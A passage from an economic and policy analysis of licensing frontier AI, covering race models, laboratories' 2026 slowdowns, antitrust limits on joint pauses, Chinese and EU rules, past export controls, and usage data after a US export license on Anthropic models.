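A firm will comply whatever its rival does if *pS* exceeds the loss from being the only one to comply, which is 2 − 0 = 2. This loss is smaller if the lone complier is better protected from its rival, or if both firms earn less when neither complies. Raising the lone complier's earnings from 0 to 1 would lower the detection rate needed from 20% to 10%. A government could do this by buying only licensed models, or by reviewing applications quickly so that a firm waiting for a license doesn't fall far behind.

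Askell and colleagues also think that developers and governments often overestimate how much their interests conflict, because they focus on who gains more rather than on what everyone could gain. If so, better information could make firms more likely to comply without a change in the law.

### Races to build the most powerful model

In the compliance game, a firm is either safe or unsafe. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), one of the best-known models of an AI race, each team instead chooses how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each of *n* teams has a random ability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If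 the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose all teams know each other's ability, and the best team is ahead of the next by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth less than *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses that level, up to the maximum of 1, so safety is low when the race is close.

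If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), again capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when abilities range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |

Disaster is more likely with more teams because the top two are usually closer in ability. It is also more likely when teams have more information about the teams' abilities. A leader that knows a rival is just behind will drop nearly all its safety precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether taking the risk would change who wins. Teams also take fewer precautions when ability matters less to who wins. If abilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster with two teams is 50% without information and 67% with it.

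These results make a good case for a license that applies to everyone. If a regulator required every team to choose *s* = 1, they would all slow down equally and the most able would still win. With full information, no team would be worse off, and the leader in a close race would gain a great deal. But this argument fails if even one capable team escapes the license. The race in the model also has a single winner, whereas in 2026 several laboratories sell AI models of similar quality. A laboratory that expects to survive in second place has less reason to take risks to finish first.

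### When regulating a race helps or harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that a safety rule can make a race worse. In its model, firms earn an amount *b* in each round of work and win a larger prize *B* after completing enough rounds. A safe firm pays for precautions. An unsafe firm skips them and works *s* times as fast, but it risks a setback, with probability *p*ᵣ, that wipes out its earnings. Over time, firms copy whichever strategy earns more.

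When the prize is large and near, unsafe firms as a group reach it *s* times as fast as safe firms would and keep it with probability 1 − *p*ᵣ. The group does better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) < 1, which is the same as *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*.

An individual firm instead compares its own payoffs from being safe and unsafe. Suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to be either. If the firm is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of a quarter. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, an average of three quarters. This second average is then multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ). Safety therefore spreads only if *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

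If cutting corners makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is above 78%, firms are careful anyway, so a rule changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, firms cut corners although they would all be better off being careful, so a rule helps. Below 33%, a rule delays a valuable technology for too little gain in safety. When the prize is far away, firms can be too cautious, and the government may need to encourage risk-taking.

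The conclusion that regulation can do harm depends on who suffers the setback. In the main model, the unsafe firm does. Han and colleagues show that the results hold if the racers share the setback, but an epidemic would mostly harm people outside the race. Counting their losses would make a rule worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33%.

Neither limit accounts for the chance of being caught. In this model, an unsafe firm that is caught loses only its earnings for that round, which hardly matter next to a huge prize. In the simulations, the per-round benefit *b* is 4 and the prize *B* is 10,000. A fine based on current revenue would be weak for the same reason if laboratories believe they are close to an enormous prize. Refusing permission to sell the winning model would be a much stronger deterrent. A follow-up by the same group, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous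 Settings* (2020), models customers who refuse to buy from a firm caught acting unsafely. That could deter a firm that sells chatbots, but not one that uses its best model internally.

### Newer models and experiments

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can observe each other and stop development. As the more advanced firm improves its technology, it raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm continues as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster over the same period. For example, it continues if another month's work would raise all future profits by 3% with a 1% chance of disaster. If the figures are 1% and 2%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

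If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop at or before a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can backfire, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

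This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who argue that information increases the danger, but the firms learn different things in the two cases. A firm has reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is almost as capable, and reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. A licensing agency could therefore publish which laboratories had complied and keep detailed capability scores private, although researchers and customers would then learn less about the models.

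Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on the disaster destroying the firms' own profits. A laboratory that expected to survive an epidemic its model helped cause would continue development for longer. In their analysis, the danger comes from developing the technology, so a license required only at release would come too late.

Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between when a laboratory develops a capability and when its rivals can see it, as happens when a company keeps its strongest model for internal use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. It also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

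*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is more favorable to competition. In its model, one developer supplies an AI model to many firms, which bear costs when it is unsafe and will pay more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally leads to more investment in safety. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because the earlier one concerns competition between developers rather than between their customers. But customers pay to prevent their own losses, such as those a bank suffers when its chatbot gives clients bad advice. They have much less reason to pay to prevent a biological attack on strangers.

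People don't always behave as these equations assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk of disaster of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' attitude to risk only partly explained their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind also led them to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which a safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5, and a player who suffers the disaster loses everything. The participants in the first study were not running companies, but the result suggests a license may work better if it keeps slower firms from feeling they have already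 lost.

### What laboratories did in 2026

The compliance game predicts that no laboratory will slow down if there is no penalty for evasion. In 2026, several did slow down or offered to, though mostly in ways that required little sacrifice.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down on September 12, and that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Endorsing it was easy because each wanted the others to slow down too. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to actually slowing down.

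Anthropic then acted alone. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He calls this "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) forecasts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

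The two descriptions are compatible, since a six-week pause could shrink Anthropic's lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a dangerous capability. Lifland expects a rule for every new model to do much more than a single long pause. Under such a rule, a company would wait before using each new model to help develop the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that this wait, if adopted throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. By his estimate, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

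*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that restraint need not hurt a company commercially. It describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff, and rivals copy them to avoid losing recruits. In the game, this effect raises the earnings of a firm that complies alone. The effect is plausible for practices that recruits care about and can see, such as publishing safety research. But Amodei acknowledges that a race to the bottom is also real, and he asks for legislation, which suggests he does not think reputation is enough.

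On November 30, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A shared limit addresses the worry about stopping alone, but without inspections or penalties each laboratory would still gain by breaking it. A limit might also narrow the gap between laboratories, because the leader would reach it first and wait while the others caught up. They would then be almost level when the limit rose, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, laboratories take the greatest risks when they are almost level.

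In October, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, although no license required it to. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. It gave up little, since the model kept its general coding skills and was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot may also have been preparing for regulation, because a week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI that generates malware or finds software vulnerabilities.

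None of these cases shows that laboratories would voluntarily accept a costly limit. Each also took place while governments were considering binding rules, so it is unclear how much laboratories would restrain themselves without that prospect.

### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Judging by the models, laboratories should agree to slow down and check on one another, but American antitrust law may forbid this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors (the "rule of reason"), but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could count as one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

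Courts may not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the premise that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall on outsiders. A laboratory's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

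The legal risk depends on how firmly the laboratories commit. A laboratory that pauses by itself has made no agreement, so it faces little risk, while a formal pact carries the most. As a middle option, each laboratory could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one laboratory's failed test would still hold back another's product. The verification and penalties that make a pause credible also make it easier to prove that the laboratories had an agreement.

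On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the complaint relies largely on the public statements of September 12, but public statements on the same day are weak evidence of an agreement. A remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, may help the plaintiffs more. He said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But companies can work together on safety without promising to slow down.

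Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the laboratories have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging". Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission objected in particular to companies seeking both an exemption and new regulation. In Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026), he says they are asking for barriers to entry and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". His concern is reasonable, since a license could keep newcomers out while an exemption lets the existing firms coordinate.

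Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many favored official guidance, a narrower option. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether the department would challenge a particular plan. Officials could use one to approve joint safety testing without approving a general slowdown. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

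Legislation would solve the problem more completely. Felstead points out that if a statute required laboratories to stop at a certain capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Even the subscribers who are suing don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The same limit could therefore be illegal if laboratories agreed on it privately but legal if a license required it. So a laboratory that wants everyone to slow down has a reason to support licensing, even if the license wouldn't protect it from new competitors.

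## Which countries gain and which lose

A license that binds every laboratory in one country does not bind their competitors abroad. Its effect on trade depends on which sales it restricts. An entry license, such as the one China requires for public AI services, controls who may sell in a country and can protect domestic firms by keeping foreign ones out. Export licenses restrict what domestic firms may sell abroad, so those firms can lose customers to foreign rivals. The US required an export license for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

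A foreign firm complies with a country's licensing rules only if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying. If compliance costs $20 million a year and the firm's profit margin before that cost is 20%, it needs more than $100 million in yearly sales in that country. A country with a tenth of the sales can impose only a tenth of the cost before the same firm stays away, so small countries have little power to set terms.

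Home firms also pay the licensing cost *K*, but most of them can't give up their home market. A costly entry license therefore protects them from foreign firms that would have sold only a little there, but hardly protects them from those that would sell a lot. The protection is much stronger if officials refuse foreign applicants, because then even firms that would profit greatly from entering can't.

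### China's registration system

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register generative AI services that they offer to the public and that could influence public opinion. They file the algorithm with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the service with the regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

The second filing is more demanding. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of its training data by hand and keep a list of about 10,000 forbidden keywords. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the 1,000 that testers draw from it. The national regulator publishes the names of services that pass, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, notes that a live product must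 prominently display its model's name and registration number. The government calls this a filing, but in practice it works as a license because officials can withhold the number.

The system has not kept the number of Chinese services small. The regulator had approved 302 by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. It added 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 796 by the end of February 2026. These figures count services, and one company can have several, but hundreds of applicants have evidently been able to manage the compliance work.

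Applications that merely call an approved model need only a lighter registration with a local office, and 481 had completed it by February. This helps small companies but steers them toward Chinese suppliers, because an application built on an unregistered foreign model doesn't qualify for the lighter registration.

The registration requirement's effect on foreign developers is harder to isolate. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. But both companies exclude Chinese users themselves, and China blocks many foreign websites, so abolishing the requirement would not make their models available there.

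Phone makers offer better evidence because they badly want Chinese customers. When Samsung launched its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024, it used Google's AI in most of the world and a model from the Chinese company Baidu in China. Apple later chose Alibaba as its AI partner there. Both companies could easily have paid for the tests, so cost doesn't explain why they chose Chinese suppliers. More likely, they didn't expect officials to approve a foreign model. If so, registration protects Chinese developers because officials can decide which models to approve, and it costs those developers little.

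### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act also sets conditions for entering its market, though developers may sell a general-purpose model without prior approval. Since August 2, 2025, they have had to keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of models sold before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

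Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. Under the Act, it can also order a model off the market, but it cannot delay a launch by holding up an application.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, but a company that stays out of Europe gives up only its European profit. If a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and makes a fifth of its sales in Europe, its European profit is 4% of worldwide revenue, so it would stay even if it expected the maximum fine every year. If it makes only a twentieth of its sales there, its European profit is 1% of worldwide revenue, and it would leave if the yearly chance of the maximum fine were above one in three. The Act is therefore more likely to deter a large American or Chinese company with few European customers than one that already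 depends on them.

European companies do not seem to think the Act protects them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on general-purpose models, partly out of concern for the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Mistral has to meet the same duties as OpenAI with far less revenue to pay for them. The open-source exemption helps with some of its models, but not with any classed as a systemic risk.

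American companies have often launched AI products late in Europe. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta did not license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to companies based in the EU.

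All of these cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and the companies mostly blamed privacy and competition law. The cases show that a rich market can lose access to products when its rules are costly or unclear, but they provide little evidence about the effects of the AI Act itself. In June 2026, Europeans got access to Fable 5 under the Act's rules, then lost it because of an American rule.

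### Has Europe set rules for the rest of the world?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of European rules beyond Europe through the market. A company that must meet strict European rules will sell one compliant product everywhere if maintaining a separate European version would cost more than the profit lost by applying the rules elsewhere. When other governments copy the law itself, the rules spread regardless of this comparison.

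Some AI products are easier than others to split into regional versions. Training a second frontier model for Europe could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a European rule about training data or safety tests affects the model that everyone uses. Companies can much more easily switch off a chatbot's memory, or its use of customers' photographs, in one region, so *V* is small for these features and companies can follow the European rules only in Europe.

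OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code's safety commitments cover models that the signatories sell worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so its apparent Brussels effect may have been mainly to make existing practices harder to abandon.

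Other governments have copied only parts of Europe's approach. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 that regulates high-impact uses and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, much as the EU does. California and New York set their thresholds ten times as high as Europe's and require only disclosure. Europe has also become less sure of its approach. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses. The Brussels effect is therefore plausible for safety testing, because a company has only one model to test, but weak for most of the rest of the Act.

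### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has restricted exports of widely used technology before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies could easily get permission to export products with keys of up to 40 bits (about a trillion possible keys), while the products they sold at home used 128-bit keys. Netscape therefore offered one version of its web browser to Americans and a weaker one to everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations.

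Foreign companies filled some of the gap. The German company Brokat sold banks an add-on that gave customers using the export versions of American browsers full-strength encryption. Surveys found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries in December 1997 and 805 from 35 countries in June 1999. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Washington lifted most restrictions on retail products in January 2000.

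Product counts don't measure market share, and reliable figures for share are hard to find because companies mostly sold encryption as a feature of other products, so the damage from the controls was disputed. An industry group forecast that they would cost American companies tens of billions of dollars by 2000. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, estimated the lost sales at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year and warned that any estimate was uncertain. Officials doubted that buyers cared so much about key length, and some of the foreign products would have appeared without the controls. In 2016 a survey led by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier found 865 encryption products, about two-thirds of them from outside the United States, although the US had relaxed the controls in 2000.

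American companies kept their lead in browsers and operating systems while the encryption controls were in force. A bank that disliked weak encryption could buy an add-on from Brokat, a foreign supplier, and keep using Netscape, so Brokat gained a small sale and Netscape lost nothing. AI models are easier to replace entirely. Vercel, an American company whose gateway connects developers to many models, says developers can switch models there by changing one line of code. An export license on a model therefore puts more of a company's foreign sales at risk than the encryption controls did.

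### Satellites after 1999

The American satellite industry is usually cited as evidence that export licenses destroy an industry's market share. After American companies helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter munitions list in March 1999. Manufacturers then needed State Department approval even for many technical discussions with foreign customers and insurers.

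According to satellite industry figures, American manufacturers' share of world satellite revenue fell from about 63% in the three years before the 1999 controls to about 42% in the years after. Critics in Congress cited a larger fall in the American share of satellite exports, from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The controls can't have caused all of that fall, because the comparison starts four years before they took effect.

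The earlier period was also unusual because American firms were building large fleets for the satellite-telephone companies Iridium and Globalstar, both of which later went bankrupt. The telecommunications crash then cut demand for new satellites, while European governments supported their own manufacturers. The American share would probably have fallen somewhat even if Congress had done nothing.

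The best evidence that the license mattered is a product designed to avoid it. The French manufacturer Alcatel offered a satellite that it advertised as free of controlled American parts and that customers could launch on a cheap Chinese rocket. Alcatel roughly doubled its market share, to about 20%, between 1998 and 2004, but only a few customers bought this satellite, so it can't explain the whole gain. The satellite also turned out to contain some controlled American components, and Alcatel's successor dropped it in 2013. Washington moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department in 2014.

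In both cases, foreign rivals already sold something nearly as good. If they hadn't, customers would have had to wait for the license or do without, and the main loss would have been sales that nobody made. How much an AI export license costs American developers likewise depends on whether foreign rivals already sell a close substitute.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license system for advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. About 120 countries, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, faced caps on chip purchases. Companies in China, Russia and other countries under American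 arms embargoes could expect to be refused licenses.

The tiers would have shifted investment among allies as well as away from rivals. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that the tiers split the EU, with western members in the top tier and much of eastern Europe in the second. A company planning a large data center would have had a reason to choose Germany over Poland, apart from any difference in land or electricity.

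For models, the rule required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open weights, and companies based in the United States or top-tier countries could generally keep weights in those countries without applying for a license. Because the license covered only the weights, foreign customers could still use the model over the internet, whereas the June 2026 requirement prevented such use. Based on Kaplan's later disclosure, the rule would also not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

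Microsoft argued in February 2025 that countries in the second tier would turn to China for AI infrastructure. It had a commercial interest, since it sells cloud computing in many of those countries, but American diplomats heard similar complaints from their governments. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so the prediction about China was never tested. The first market evidence on restricting a model comes from the license requirement of June 2026.

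### How allies reacted in June 2026

After the June license, politicians from the center to the far right called for less dependence on American AI. Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, likened the license to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers, and the French and Dutch far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders joined the calls for European AI. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warning that Europe needs its own models "or face digital colonization." Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it didn't learn from the episode and diversify.

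Changes in purchasing are better evidence than statements. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency has made a similar change, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the loss of Anthropic's models. But an intelligence agency seldom picks a new data system within a few weeks, so the June license probably strengthened the case for a decision already under way.

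Foreign developers immediately saw an opportunity. The Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 one day after Fable went offline, according to *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026). Zhipu's shares rose over 30% the following Monday, but investors were reacting to a strong new model as well as to Anthropic's trouble. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing presented new models as alternatives to Anthropic's.

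Mistral's prospects improved less than the speeches suggest. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted by Gordon, expected companies and governments to explore Mistral, Canada's Cohere and capable Chinese models until Washington clarified its criteria. The German Marshall Fund says Mistral has grown steadily. But AI Frontiers points out that Meta's capital spending of $125 billion for 2026 exceeds Germany's defense budget, and Meta's models still don't match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral can't spend nearly that much, but it has a better chance with governments, banks and defense companies that will accept a weaker model in exchange for control over it.

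Requiring a license for one company's models, such as Anthropic's, can also move foreign customers to an American competitor, unless they expect that competitor's models to need a license next. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defenses, according to Gordon.

### How much Europe lost in the short run

AI Frontiers argued on June 19, while the license was in force, that the short-run harm to Europe was limited. It expected Washington to restore access, partly because the restriction on foreign employees would have crippled Anthropic's own research. It also thought other models were good enough for most work, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and free of controls, and open models were only months behind. It added that European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models.

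The first prediction came true within two weeks. The second is convincing for ordinary business, since Fable had been on sale for only four days and few companies can have come to rely on it. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but after only four days they can go back to what they used before.

AI Frontiers acknowledges that cyber defense is the exception. Institutions in about 15 countries had received access to Mythos to find flaws in important software, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had negotiated access only in early June, about two months after the first American organizations. Washington then restored American organizations' access first, so allied defenders lost more time. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. Aura Salla,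 a Finnish member of the European Parliament, disagreed, saying Europe was better off without models whose safeguards were so weak. But attackers had not lost access to similar tools, which weakens her argument.

For most customers, the lasting change was in the risk of depending on one supplier. Suppose a European company gains $2 million a year by using the best American model instead of its next choice, and a sudden cutoff would cost it $5 million. It should keep using the American model unless it thinks the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 40%. But if a backup contract costs $100,000 a year and would prevent most of the loss, it is worth buying once that chance exceeds about 2%. The events of June 2026 could easily have raised a company's estimate above 2%, but probably not above 40%. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, described this kind of response, saying that American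 companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from non-US suppliers.

### Did the license send customers to Chinese models?

The most detailed public figures on model use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from dozens of companies. Chinese models were already ahead of American ones there before the license. 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑*, a report for China's National Business Daily, found them ahead for the sixth week running in the first week of June. Use before and after the order can be compared with 宋's 2026 reports for the same newspaper on the next three weeks, *18.42万亿Token！中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑*, *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* and *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑*. The table gives trillions of tokens. The Chinese and American columns count only models that made the weekly ranking, and the last column is calculated from the others.

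| Week in June 2026 | Ranked Chinese models | Ranked American models | All models | Ranked Chinese share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (before Fable's release) | 14.19 | 3.20 | 36.1 | 39% |
| 8–14 (license imposed on the 12th) | 18.42 | 5.72 | 44.6 | 41% |
| 15–21 (first full week) | 18.81 | 5.76 | 46.7 | 40% |
| 22–28 (second full week) | 20.39 | 4.25 | 46.7 | 44% |

Growth in the use of Chinese models slowed from 30% to 2% in the week of June 15, when it should have sped up if the license had driven customers to China. Use of American models rose slightly that week. It fell by 26% the following week, but nearly all of that decline could be due to Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropping out of the ranking, which removed all of its tokens from the American total. The decline was 1.51 trillion tokens, and Sonnet had ranked just below a model with 1.69 trillion.

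The license can explain little of the longer rise in Chinese models' use. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that these models had about 2% of OpenRouter's use in mid-2025. Even if the license caused their entire increase between the first and last weeks of June, it would account for only about a tenth of the rise over the year. American companies had also started switching before June. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that they sent over 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week from February 8, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

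Price explains the trend much better. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, while Fable 5 cost $50, about 14 times as much. The startup Lindy, which had been paying Anthropic more than it paid its two dozen or so employees, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek that month. Its head called the move "a very, very simple business decision" in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

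A later price cut drew customers back to an American model. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% over the summer, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). By the second week of September, Luna was the most used model on OpenRouter, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Customers who had left because they no longer trusted American access would have had little reason to return for a discount.

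Chinese laboratories' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway also grew no faster after the license than before it. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that the four Chinese laboratories it counts as open-weight suppliers rose from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June. Their share reached 36% in July. But GLM-5.2 gained customers far faster than tokens in its first two weeks, so many companies were evidently trying it without moving much work to it. They may have wanted a backup, or they may just have been curious about a new model.

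Fable recovered quickly, with daily use returning almost exactly to its earlier level in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Nine in ten of the teams using it were new to the model, and Vercel concludes that the returning work came from different customers. That may overstate the loss of early customers, because a model on sale for a month will attract many teams that missed its first four days. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, then returned to 65% in July.

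A slower loss of trust could still be happening. The Chinese models in OpenRouter's rankings accounted for about 48% of all tokens on the platform in mid-September and 53% in the week to November 22. Nobody can tell from those figures how much is due to lingering distrust and how much to cheaper models. Companies that sign multiyear contracts will also take longer to react than developers who can switch models by changing a line of code.

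### Tokens and money

OpenRouter's figures exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own computers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Excluding the first three omits a great deal of American business, since large companies usually buy directly from OpenAI or through a cloud provider. Excluding the last omits much of the use of Chinese open-weight models. The weekly rankings also don't separate users by country, so they can't show whether Europeans switched more than Americans did.

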